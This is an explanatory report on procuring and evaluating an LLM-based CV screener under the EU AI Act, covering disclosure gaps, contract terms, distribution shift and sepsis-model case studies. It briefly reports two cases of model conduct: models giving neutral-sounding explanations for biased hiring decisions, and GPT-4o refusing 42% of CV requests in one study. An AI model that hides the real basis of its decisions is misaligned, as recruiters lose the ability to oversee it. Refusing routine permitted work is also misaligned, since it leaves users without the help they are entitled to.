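*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) examines these problems for a recruitment system much like the city's. Researchers in Pisa worked with software developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, several of whom are co-authors. They called the result HR-RAI ("High Risk - Responsible Artificial Intelligence").

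The group first agreed on terminology and on an example system, which reads CVs and job descriptions, scores the applicants and draws up a shortlist for recruiters. The system uses another company's general-purpose model without further training. The group then broke down Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV of the Act into 94 requirements and wrote 488 questions about them. Finally, it compared the information a provider would need with what model companies have to share under the Act and the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in 2025.

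One question is which features of a candidate the provider assumes will predict job performance. The provider could supply as evidence the instructions it gives the model, the opinion of recruitment experts, or the results of an ablation test, in which it removes one item from a CV and records how the score changes. It can produce all of these without the model company's help. Another question is whether the provider can see the whole computation behind a score, including the parts that third parties perform. A provider that uses a closed model depends largely on its supplier's documents to answer this.

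Punzi and colleagues concluded that the Code does not close the gaps that the Act leaves. The Code includes a Model Documentation Form, on which a model company records details such as the model's intended purpose, known limitations and integration requirements. But the form largely follows the division between Annexes XI and XII, so downstream providers still receive much less than the authorities. Annex XII has a few practical items of its own, such as maximum input size, so Punzi and colleagues slightly overstate the difference when they call the downstream list a strict subset of the authorities' list. However, these items do not help to explain a score.

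Model companies can also decline to sign the Code and show compliance another way. Even a signature has limited legal value because, according to the European Parliament's timeline, only harmonised standards create a presumption of conformity, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. If the vendor tells the city that its supplier "follows the Code", the city should ask for the information the vendor received.

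The study bases its conclusion about gaps on the legal texts. The group did not ask model companies for documents or count how many of the 488 questions a real provider could answer, and it left user testing of the toolkit for later research. The bank's staff have practical experience of the problem, but as buyers of models they also benefit if suppliers have to disclose more. The legal comparison is sound on its main point, that the downstream list omits training methods and design choices. It is unclear how much this matters for a particular product, because a vendor can measure a good deal about its product's performance without that information.

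In the study's supply chain diagram, a bank develops the system and its human resources department uses it, so recruiters could ask a colleague what the developers know. The city is in a worse position because it deals with a separate company that has its own secrets and lawyers.

Buyers comparing AI model companies can consult the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project begun at Stanford University that scores companies on how much they disclose publicly. A company with a low score may still tell paying customers more in confidence. Even a high score does not mean that anyone has tested the model on job applications.

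### What the first provider owes a new provider

An organisation that becomes a provider itself has stronger rights to information under the Act. Suppose the city bought a general office assistant to draft letters and begins using it to rank job applicants. This change of purpose may make the city the provider of a high-risk system. If so, the assistant's supplier is the "initial provider", and Article 25(2) requires it to cooperate closely with the city.

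This duty now expressly includes documents, known limitations and access for testing. Under the amended text on the European Commission's page, the documents must be sufficient to assess compliance with Article 16, which lists the obligations of providers of high-risk systems. This standard is useful because it depends on what the recipient can do with the documents, not on their length. If the city cannot use them to assess whether the assistant meets the accuracy requirements, the supplier has not provided enough. The duty to disclose limitations covers only problems the supplier already knows about. The supplier would have to disclose a result it had withheld, but would not have to investigate foreign degrees for the first time. The city would need the testing access to investigate them itself, and the word "targeted" in the article suggests that it could not demand unlimited access.

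A city that repurposes an office assistant for recruitment therefore has a clearer right to documents than one that buys a product made for recruitment. That right is a poor reason to repurpose a system, because the city would also take on the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. But Article 25(2) shows what the legislators thought somebody needs to take responsibility for a system another company built, and an ordinary deployer can ask for the same things in a contract.

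Article 25(2) covers whoever first supplied an AI system. As it is worded, a company that supplies only a model owes the vendor information under Articles 25(4) and 53 instead. Like the other high-risk rules for recruitment software, Article 25(2) will not apply until 2 December 2027.

It also exempts the initial provider from cooperating or handing over documents if the provider has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This makes sense for the office assistant, whose supplier may never have wanted it used for hiring. The exemption seems unlikely to help a vendor whose product was already high-risk when a customer rebranded or modified it, because the customer would not be changing it into a high-risk system.

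### Whether "not for high-risk use" is enough

Suppliers of general-purpose tools can add a sentence to their terms of service forbidding all high-risk use, and every supplier has a reason to do so. If that sentence is enough to trigger the exclusion in Article 25(2), suppliers will seldom have to hand over any documents under that provision.

The suppliers have a reasonable case. The Act lets them rule out high-risk use, and a plain prohibition does so clearly. A small company that sells a note-taking tool cannot prepare compliance files for every customer that might use it to select staff, grade exams or assess benefit claims. If its prohibition had no effect, it might have to withdraw from the EU or charge all its customers for work that only a few need.

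But some suppliers forbid the use of their tool for recruitment in their terms and then advertise it to human resources departments. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification, such a ban does not exempt the tool from high-risk status. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft as presuming that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes unless the supplier takes coherent steps to exclude them, and warns that this "may set a high bar". It also notes that many suppliers of general-purpose AI explicitly mention recruitment in their marketing.

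The draft covers how systems are classified, so it does not directly settle what "clearly specified" means in Article 25(2). Until the Commission publishes its value chain guidelines, the most sensible reading is probably that the same standard applies to both classification and Article 25(2). Otherwise, a supplier could profit from selling its tool for recruitment and still refuse to help customers who use it for that purpose.

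The city's rights and duties would then depend largely on the supplier's marketing. If the supplier promoted its assistant for recruitment, the assistant would probably count as high-risk from the start, and the supplier, as its provider, would owe the city instructions for use. If the supplier consistently ruled out recruitment, the city would have the provider's duties and no right to the supplier's help with them, which is a strong reason not to use the assistant for hiring.

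The purpose-built CV screener can have a similar problem with the model it is built on. The model company's acceptable use policy might forbid automated assessment of job applicants, or allow it only under certain conditions. Annex XII entitles the vendor to that policy, so the city should ask the vendor for a copy and for written confirmation that the product complies with it. If the product breaches the policy, the model company might cut off the vendor's access in the middle of a recruitment round.

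### The trade-secret objection

Vendors and model companies often refuse requests because the information is a trade secret, and the Act gives them some support. Article 53(1)(b) protects intellectual property and confidential business information. Article 25(5) does too, but it refers only to paragraphs 2 and 3 of that article. This looks like a numbering mistake, because paragraph 3 contains no duty to share information and paragraph 4 does. The amending regulation did not change the reference. A supplier would still have a good argument that its secrets deserve protection under paragraph 4, since under Recital 88 suppliers should help providers without compromising their own trade secrets.

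A deployer can usually get the fact it needs without learning the vendor's trade secrets. An error rate for applicants over 50 doesn't reveal the model's weights or source code, and neither do the date of a test, the number of CVs in it or their languages. A vendor may worry that a poor result will embarrass it or that a competitor will quote it, but a confidentiality agreement can deal with most of that.

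The objection is stronger for some other material. If the vendor's exact instructions to the model leaked, applicants could write CVs to suit them. A list of tricks that fool the product would be even more useful to a dishonest applicant. A public test set could end up in a later model's training data. In these cases, the vendor could let city staff read the documents at its office without taking copies, or pay an independent expert to confirm particular facts.

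Vendors also have reason to be more careful with a city than with a private customer, because freedom of information laws may require a public body to release documents when a journalist or competitor asks for them. These laws generally make some exception for commercial secrets, but the city may have to justify using it. The contract should therefore identify the confidential documents and require the city to consult the vendor before releasing them. Offering these terms at the start removes one of the vendor's better reasons for refusing to share the documents.

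### What to ask for and put in the contract

The city has most influence before it signs. It should put its main demands in the tender documents, because procurement law limits how far a public body can change a contract after awarding it. It can also borrow questions from HR-RAI, such as which languages the system supports, how the provider checked any translations, and whether the people who labelled the test data knew the field. Ten questions linked to actual decisions would be more useful than all 488, because many of the 488 concern the provider's internal procedures and the answers would take months to read.

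The table gives a question and a possible contract term for each kind of gap.

| Gap | Question to the vendor | Contract term |
|---|---|---|
| Known but withheld | Do you have results for different age groups, and what are they? | The vendor delivers the test reports before first use, in confidence if necessary |
| Never measured | How many CVs with foreign degrees have you tested? | The vendor runs the missing test by an agreed date |
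| Measured on other cases | Which posts, countries and languages did the test CVs represent? | The vendor describes its test set and lets the city test its own cases |
| Out of date | Which version of the model did you test, and which do you use now? | The vendor gives notice of a new version and repeats the agreed tests |
| Too vague to use | What counted as a correct result, and who decided? | An annex defines each metric and gives the number of cases |

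A vendor's promise to provide information is worth little unless breaking it has consequences. The city could withhold the final payment until the reports arrive, and keep the right to suspend the product or leave the contract without penalty if a new model version fails the agreed tests. It should also check that the vendor's standard terms don't forbid testing, since some software licences restrict benchmarking.

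Public buyers don't have to write all this from scratch. The Community of Practice on Public Procurement of AI has produced EU model contractual clauses with the Commission's support. Punzi and colleagues describe them as an emerging reference that could reduce differences in bargaining power, and also mention sample clauses from the Society for Computers and Law. The EU clauses first appeared in September 2023, before the Act became law, so a city should use the latest version and check it against the 2026 amendment. The city will also need to add details specific to this purchase, such as which age groups the vendor must report on or how many days' notice the city needs before a model changes.

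The Act sets no deadline for the AI Office's voluntary contract terms under Article 25(4), and Punzi and colleagues reported that none had appeared. Those terms would govern the vendor's contract with its suppliers, so they would help the city only indirectly. They also may not cover models well, because the sentence providing for them does not mention models.

Since the city has no contract with the model company, it has to rely on the vendor for information from that company. Its contract with the vendor can require the vendor to forward, within a few days, any notice about known weaknesses, incidents or the withdrawal of a model version. The vendor will reasonably refuse to promise information that its supplier won't provide. The city should therefore ask mainly for results that the vendor can produce by testing its own product, and for a statement of what the vendor requested from the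 model company but did not receive.

Disclosure has limits even when everyone cooperates. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that duties on providers to disclose information do not adequately solve the problem of responsibility divided among many parties. They write about AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, and the CV screener is much simpler. But the model company could disclose everything it knows about its model, and the vendor everything it knows about its product, without either having run tests on applications for care posts in this city.

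A large vendor may refuse to negotiate with a small city. Several cities could then agree on the same questions and buy together, which would also spare the vendor from answering each city separately. If the vendor still refuses to answer, the city can limit the product to posts for which it has adequate evidence, or choose another vendor. Either way, it should record the unanswered question in its gap register so that nobody later mistakes the refusal for a satisfactory answer.

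## Why a provider's test results may not hold where the system is used

Suppose the vendor answers all the city's questions. Its test report is recent, covers the current model version, defines a correct result and gives the CV screener's accuracy as 93%. The city could still find that the screener judges only 85% of the city's own applications correctly, even though nobody has made a mistake or changed the software. The Act's rule on representative test data reduces this risk but does not remove it.

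### Expected error for the vendor and for the city

Let x be a case that reaches the system, in this example an application and the job description that goes with it. Let y be the correct answer, such as "interview" or "no interview", and h(x) the system's answer. The loss L(y, h(x)) is the cost of that answer when y is correct. In the simplest version, it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. P describes how often each combination of x and y occurs in the vendor's testing, and Q how often each occurs in the city. The two expected errors are:

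- error(P) = E[L(y, h(x))], with (x, y) drawn from P
- error(Q) = E[L(y, h(x))], with (x, y) drawn from Q

E is the expected value, an average in which common cases count for more than rare ones. When the loss is 1 or 0, error(P) is the share of cases the system gets wrong under the vendor's test conditions, which is 7% in this example. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, define the two errors the same way and call P the source and Q the target. The system h is the same in both lines, so if the errors differ, P and Q must differ.

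The vendor tested a limited number of CVs, so its 7% is also only an estimate of error(P). Testing more CVs of the same kind would make that estimate more precise, but the city would learn nothing more about error(Q).

### What can differ between the test and the city

The frequency of each combination can be split up in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y given x) = P(y) × P(x given y)

P(x) is how common each kind of application is, and P(y) is how common each correct answer is. P(y given x) is the chance that a particular application deserves an interview. P(x given y) is how common each kind of application is among those that deserve an interview. The usual names for distribution shifts, as in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), depend on which of these changes.

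| Name | What changes | What stays the same | In the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y given x) | More applicants have foreign qualifications |
| Prior probability shift, or label shift | P(y) | P(x given y) | Fewer of the applicants are suitable |
| Concept shift | P(y given x) | P(x), in the simplest case | The city wants different qualities from the employers in the test |

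Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs, while the correct answer for any given input stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it with cartoons.

For the CV screener, suppose that accuracy is 95% on standard CVs and 75% on CVs with foreign qualifications. The vendor's test set contained 90% standard CVs, while the city gets equal numbers of both:

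- vendor: 0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 75% = 93%
- city: 0.50 × 95% + 0.50 × 75% = 85%

The city's error rate of 15% is more than double the vendor's 7% because a larger share of the city's applicants have foreign degrees. The product misjudges a quarter of such applications in both places, so an individual applicant with a foreign degree is no more likely to be misjudged in the city.

Prior probability shift is a change in how common each outcome is. The standard example is a disease that looks the same in every infected person but is more common in one town than in another. In recruitment, perhaps half the applicants for a hard-to-fill care post are suitable, but only a tenth of the applicants for a popular office job are.

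Suppose the screener recommends 80% of suitable applicants (its sensitivity) and passes over 90% of unsuitable ones (its specificity). The table shows the results for 1,000 applicants for each post. The positive predictive value is the share of recommended applicants who are suitable.

| | Half are suitable | A tenth are suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 100 |
| Suitable and recommended | 400 | 80 |
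| Unsuitable applicants | 500 | 900 |
| Unsuitable but recommended | 50 | 90 |
| All recommended applicants | 450 | 170 |
| Positive predictive value | 89% | 47% |

For the popular job, more than half of the recommendations are wrong, although the screener is as good at recognising suitable and unsuitable applicants as before. Its overall accuracy rises from 85% to 89% because it sees many more unsuitable applicants and does not recommend most of them. A city that compared only the accuracy figures would conclude that the product works better for the office job.

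These two shifts often occur together, since a post that attracts more unsuitable people also attracts different CVs. The distinction still matters because it determines which of the vendor's figures the city can reuse. These are the accuracy for each kind of CV under covariate shift, and the sensitivity and specificity under prior probability shift.

Concept shift means that the right answer for the same input changes. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), which describes a CV-screening system for Japan, gives an example. Employers there commonly recruit on potential, so recruiters read applicants' open-ended answers for signs of growth, motivation and fit with the company. Each company has its own standards and often doesn't publish them. The same application may therefore deserve an interview at one employer but not at another.

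*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes concept shift as the hardest kind of dataset shift for any system that learns from examples, because no method can cope with arbitrary changes in what counts as correct. The city can also easily overlook it, because the vendor's report may give the mix of CVs in its test set, but the preferences of the recruiters who marked them are harder to summarise.

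### When the city can reweight the vendor's results

The calculation that turned 93% into 85% is called reweighting. The city multiplies the vendor's accuracy for each kind of case by that kind's share of its own applications, then adds up the results. This takes little work and doesn't require access to the system. It is valid when each kind of case stays the same internally and only its share changes, which *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls sub-population shift.

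A group with the same name may have a different makeup in the vendor's test data than among the city's applicants. Suppose the vendor's 75% accuracy for foreign qualifications combines 80% for degrees from other EU countries and 60% for degrees from elsewhere, and that three-quarters of those test CVs had EU degrees. If only a quarter of the city's foreign-qualified applicants have EU degrees, accuracy for that group is 65%, and overall accuracy is 80% instead of 85%. The city should therefore ask for results by categories likely to affect performance, which may be finer than the ones the vendor chose. Reweighting also gives wrong results if the city uses a different standard of suitability or a different configuration of the product.

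Reweighting also makes results from very small groups a bigger problem. If half the city's applicants have foreign degrees but the provider tested only a handful of such CVs, those few CVs could determine half of the reweighted figure.

Reweighting cannot account for a kind of case that the vendor never tested. The general method gives each test case a weight of Q(x)/P(x), so a CV that is twice as common in the city as in the vendor's tests counts double. If P(x) is zero, the weight is undefined, and there is no test result to apply it to. Chen and Xia show that the correct answers outside the tested range could be anything without contradicting the source data. The vendor could run ten thousand more tests on the same kinds of CV and learn nothing about the missing kind, unless it assumes that the missing kind is similar to those it tested.

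The city can still work out how much the untested applications could affect overall accuracy. Suppose that a tenth of its applications are in Romanian, that the vendor tested none of these, and that the reweighted accuracy for the rest is 93%. Overall accuracy must then lie between 84%, if the system gets every Romanian application wrong, and 94%, if it gets them all right. A manager who cares only about the total may accept that range, but accuracy for the Romanian-speaking applicants could be anything from 0% to 100%.

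Chen and Xia offer a partial solution. Their method pairs each case in the target with similar cases in the source using entropic optimal transport, which looks for the matching with the smallest total difference between paired cases. It then measures how much the paired inputs and their correct answers differ, and uses both measurements to calculate an upper limit on the target error. That limit depends on how sharply the system's output can change when the input changes slightly. If a different layout can move a CV's score by twenty points, the limit may be too high to be useful. The method also needs cases with known answers from both the source and the target. A city that has those for its own applications can measure the error directly, though the method could still help to explain the result.

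### Testing the model is not testing the system

All these calculations assume that the city uses the same h that the vendor tested. But the city's system consists of a language model, the vendor's instructions, the city's job descriptions, any documents the product looks up, the settings that control randomness, and a recruiter who reads the result. Changing any of these can change the decisions, even if the applications are identical.

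Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested how realistic details affect bias in hiring decisions. They gave language models CVs that differed only in signs of the applicant's race or gender, and asked whether to interview the person. The models showed very little bias when the task was simple and included an instruction not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks then kept that instruction but added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these additions, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The differences favoured Black over white applicants and women over men.

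The instruction about the top 10% matters most to the city because it is the kind a busy recruitment team would add. A vendor could truthfully report that its product showed no bias in testing, and a customer could then introduce bias by adding such an instruction in a text box. The models' explanations did not reveal the bias, since they gave neutral-sounding reasons for biased decisions. Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps to below 2.5% by editing the model's internal representations of race and gender, but a vendor that can access its model only through an API can't normally do that.

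Protective measures can also interact with the model. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports tests of five models on Japanese-format CVs with Japanese prompts. All five favoured women, as models had in Western studies, and telling them to disregard names and gender did not remove the bias. The researchers also compared results with and without a privacy filter, but had to leave out GPT-4o because it refused 42% of the requests. An organisation that tests its filter and model separately could miss such a problem.

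Test results may also not reflect how people use the output. If the screener ranks the best of 300 applicants 25th, it will still score well on most measures of ranking quality, even if the recruiter reads only the top 20.

Few published methods test these combinations. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews the literature on system integration audits, which examine how the parts of an AI system work together and with their surroundings. Of the 4,259 documents screened, 58 qualified. These looked at three kinds of connection: between components of one system, between a system and the setting where people use it, and between several AI systems. For the CV screener, the three could be the text extractor passing a CV to the model, the recruiter reading the ranking, and a second AI product writing interview questions from the screener's summary.

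Of the 58 documents, 65.5% proposed or conceptualised an audit approach instead of applying an existing one. Only around a quarter discussed the involvement of outside vendors, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Technical performance was the quality most often assessed, but most of the measures covered only the model, and many documents treated them as measures of the whole system. Davis and colleagues cite an audit of AI systems for recognising skin cancer that reported only model-level figures such as sensitivity. About 10% of the documents covered compatibility, meaning whether the connected parts work properly together, and about 7% covered oversight, meaning who has the authority to make and overrule decisions.

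Many of these documents still relied on model figures, even though the reviewers had selected them because they looked beyond the model. But the review is weaker evidence about what companies do. The database searches, run in November 2024, covered mainly academic work in English, so they would have missed vendors' unpublished tests and anything more recent. The review also can't show how often faulty integration harms people, because it counts methods rather than failures. Only seven of the documents, about 12%, covered hiring, so a city would find little to copy.

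### Measuring a stand-in for what matters

The city wants to know whether the screener picks people who would do the job well. Nobody can observe the job performance of applicants who weren't hired, so a test needs a substitute for it, commonly recruiters' ratings or records of whom an employer hired in the past.

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that both are poor standards, because human recruiters also make mistakes and have biases. The formula then measures error against the wrong y, and reweighting cannot correct this.

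The researchers avoided this problem by creating pairs of CVs in which they knew beforehand which was better. They began with 186 real job descriptions and had language models write a CV that met exactly the required qualifications for a job. They then removed one, two or three of those qualifications to make a weaker version, or added preferred ones to make a stronger version. A sound screener should always choose the CV with more relevant qualifications, and should decline to choose when two CVs have the same qualifications and differ only in signs of race or gender.

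This test gives clearer results than measuring agreement with recruiters, but it covers less. It can show that a screener overlooks a missing certificate, but not whether ten years in a hospital should count for more than a recent diploma, which is the sort of choice recruiters face. Castleman and colleagues describe good performance on their measures as necessary but not sufficient for real-world validity. A city could use both methods and look closely at cases where the results disagree.

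### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known example of a vendor's figures failing to hold is a model in Epic Systems' patient-record software. Every 15 minutes, the model scored each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Hundreds of American hospitals were using it when researchers at the University of Michigan published the first independent validation in 2021.

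The researchers examined the scores for 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, or 7%. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model would give 1. The AUC in Epic's own documents and related research was between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the alert threshold that the hospitals used, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations. Only 12% of the alerts were correct.

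Epic replied that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning that should come before real use, and that their threshold suited a team that wanted to flag more potential cases. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms. But the AUC does not depend on the threshold, so the choice of threshold can't explain the drop to 0.63.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained why Epic's model performed worse in Michigan's test than in Epic's own. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and had set its onset at the time when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones and excluded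 scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but used a definition that was not clinically meaningful. Much of the gap seems to come from how sepsis was defined and which scores were counted, and less from Michigan's patients being unusual. A recruitment test would have the same flaw if the screener were given a recruiter's notes and then scored on how often it agreed with that recruiter.

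Later validations of the same model at other hospitals gave AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train further on their own patients' data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. To make the sites comparable, they set each site's alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

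| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, and this time the vendor's range of 0.83 to 0.86 was about right. But the product still behaved very differently from site to site. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

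The table also shows how reweighting can fail. If Michigan had known only its own sepsis rate of 4.1% and MetroHealth's results, a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 96%, the formula would have predicted that nearly 40% of alerts would be correct. In fact, 13% were. The calculation assumes that patients without sepsis are alike in both places, but Michigan's site was a large specialist centre, and Wong and colleagues suggest that complex patients and infections that begin in hospital make prediction harder. The comparison isn't perfect, because each site had trained its own variant of the model. Clinicians could also see the alerts, which may have affected which tests and antibiotics they ordered, and therefore which patients were counted as having sepsis.

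Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, isolated the effect of the definition. They ran the second version at another group of American hospitals, with its scores hidden from clinicians, and compared the same scores for the same patients with three established definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition used for hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under the one common in research and 0.85 under the one for public health monitoring.

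In their data, easy cases also raised the overall figure. Under the research definition, the AUC was 0.89 for all patients but only 0.75 for those admitted through the emergency department. More than two-thirds of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and sepsis was very rare among them. A vendor can raise its screener's overall figure in the same way by including many clearly unqualified applicants in its test set. The city would do better to ask how well the screener ranks applicants who meet the basic requirements.

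As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations used the new version, while more than 100 still used the original, according to Wong and colleagues.

### Whether stronger models close the gap

One could object that much of this evidence concerns old technology. Epic's first model was a fairly simple statistical formula. A large language model is trained on text from most fields and in many languages, so few CVs are unlike anything in its training data, and each generation makes fewer mistakes. If accuracy rose to 98% on standard CVs and 94% on those with foreign qualifications, overall accuracy would be 97.6% on the vendor's mix of CVs and 96% on the city's. The city might then reasonably stop worrying about its mix of applicants.

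Some studies suggest that a system's performance can hold across settings. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* reports that GPT-4o performed similarly on 4,917 cases in ten languages, all well represented on the internet. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports that the signs of sepsis varied greatly between departments of one hospital, but that machine learning models were less affected by this variation than fixed scoring rules.

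For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), Rutunda, Williams and colleagues collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda. Experts rated the answers that five language models and local clinicians gave to about 500 of them. All five models scored higher than the clinicians in English. In Kinyarwanda, four of the models scored only 0.15 points lower on a five-point scale, and still scored higher than the clinicians.

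The fifth model, Meditron-70B, produced unusable answers in Kinyarwanda. Its English results did not show this, and a deployer faces the same problem with any language that its vendor hasn't tested. The study's questions were also cleaner than those a system receives in real use. Nurses had rejected 1,534 of the original 7,143 questions as incomplete, inaudible or otherwise unsuitable, and linguists had corrected the transcripts. A health worker who asks a vague question over a bad microphone may get a worse answer than the study suggests.

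*Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* compares Polish and English versions of the same medical cases. It also reports that the language gap depended strongly on the model, even though Polish is far more common online than Kinyarwanda. So a good result for one model in ten languages doesn't show that another model will do as well in any of them.

The same pattern appears in recruitment. Castleman and colleagues repeated their test with CVs for nurse practitioners and with real, anonymised CVs posted on Reddit. The table shows how often each of four of their nine models chose the better-qualified applicant, as a share of pairs.

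| Model | Software engineers, constructed CVs | Nurse practitioners, constructed CVs | Software engineers, real CVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 93% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 90% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 59% | 43% |

Across all nine models, the average score was nine percentage points lower on real CVs than on constructed ones. Larger and newer models generally did better, but Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma 3 12B were almost level on the constructed CVs and eleven points apart on the real ones. A buyer who saw only the scores for constructed CVs would have had no reason to prefer either. Most models' errors consisted mainly of declining to choose, which does little harm if a person then decides, but a product that must rank every applicant can't decline.

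These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher. Better models are less affected by a change in the share of applicants who are suitable, but they are still affected. If a model recommends 95% of suitable applicants and rejects 95% of unsuitable ones, 95% of its recommendations are correct when half the applicants are suitable, but only 68% are when a tenth are suitable.

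A stronger model helps least when the right answer depends on the employer. A model can't infer a standard that the city has never written down, however much it has read about recruitment. The city can narrow this gap by putting its criteria into the job description, but the results of Karvonen and Marks are a reason to test again afterwards. Larger models don't reliably treat groups more equally either. Claude Sonnet 4 was better than GPT-5 at spotting qualifications, but when Castleman and colleagues forced the models to choose between equally qualified applicants, GPT-5 selected the different groups at nearly equal rates and Claude Sonnet 4 did not.

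The objection is partly right. With a strong model and a widely used language, the city can expect a smaller loss of accuracy than the older medical examples suggest. It can then spend more of its testing time on its own selection criteria, its configuration and any unusual groups of applicants. But it first needs to know that the product uses a strong model, because a vendor that charges a fixed price and pays its supplier for each CV has a financial reason to choose a cheaper model.

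## What the law requires and allows deployers to evaluate

A city can test how the CV screener handles its own applicants. The EU AI Act neither forbids this nor expressly requires it. Article 26 lists what deployers of high-risk systems must do, Article 27 requires some of them to assess the effects on fundamental rights, and Article 25 sets out when a deployer takes on the provider's duties. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces all three articles as they have stood since July 2026. The articles apply to recruitment software from 2 December 2027.

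### What Article 26 requires

Deployers must take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions. If the CV screener's manual requires recruiters to read every application that scores within five points of the cut-off, the city has to give them time for this. Deployers must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A recruiter who needs a manager's permission to move an applicant up the list lacks that authority.

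The duty on input data applies only as far as the deployer controls the data. Applicants write the CVs, but the city writes the job descriptions, designs the application form and decides which applications go through the screener. It has to ensure that the data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. A ten-year-old job description that asks for qualifications the city no longer wants would not meet the relevance requirement.

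"Representative" is harder to apply, because a single CV can't be representative. The most workable reading is that the applications should be of the kind the system is meant for. If the intended purpose covers applications in English and German, the city shouldn't submit any in Romanian. But the city can check this only if the vendor has specified the inputs, which Article 13 requires the vendor to do only "when appropriate".

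Once the system is running, the city must monitor it on the basis of the instructions and, where relevant, tell the provider what it finds. If the city has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when recruiters follow the instructions, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use.

That is a low threshold, because the deployer needs only a reason to think that there may be a risk. But the Act takes its meaning of "risk" from product safety law, where the harm has to go beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the intended purpose. One badly judged CV would not normally qualify, but a test in which the screener consistently ranked applicants with foreign degrees below equally qualified ones probably would. The city might then have to stop using the screener for all posts, even if it had tested only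 applications for care work, because the duty is to suspend the use of "that system". Unfortunately, this means a deployer that never tests is less likely to find a reason to suspend.

If the city identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Under the Act, serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination in hiring could count even if nobody is physically hurt.

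Some of the other duties also affect an evaluation:

- A public authority may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database. The city can check this before it spends any money on tests.
- An employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. The city must also tell applicants that it uses the screener to help make decisions about them.
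- Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if they control them. If the vendor holds the logs, the city needs a contract term that gives it copies, or it may be unable to reconstruct why an applicant got a low score.

Article 26 contains no express general duty to test a system before using it.

### Whether the Act implies a duty to test

One can still argue that a deployer's express duties sometimes require testing. For the city, the argument would go like this:

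1. The city must ensure that the input data it controls suits the system's purpose, give its overseers the support they need and, under Article 27, identify specific risks of harm to particular groups.
2. Whether it has done these things properly depends on how the system behaves with the city's own applications.
3. The city cannot judge that behaviour without evidence.
4. The provider's documents may not contain the evidence, because the vendor never measured it or measured it on different cases.
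5. The city can then get the evidence only by testing the system or having someone else test it.

If this is right, a city with such a gap has to test the system before using it or change its plans so that it no longer needs the missing fact. For example, it could have recruiters read all Romanian applications without the screener.

Steps 3 and 4 are hard to dispute after cases such as the Epic sepsis model. Step 2 holds better for some duties than for others. An official can see that a job description is out of date without running any software. Step 2 is stronger for oversight, because a recruiter needs to know which errors to look for. The biased decisions that Karvonen and Marks studied came with neutral-sounding explanations, so a recruiter who read only the screener's written reasons could repeatedly approve biased rankings.

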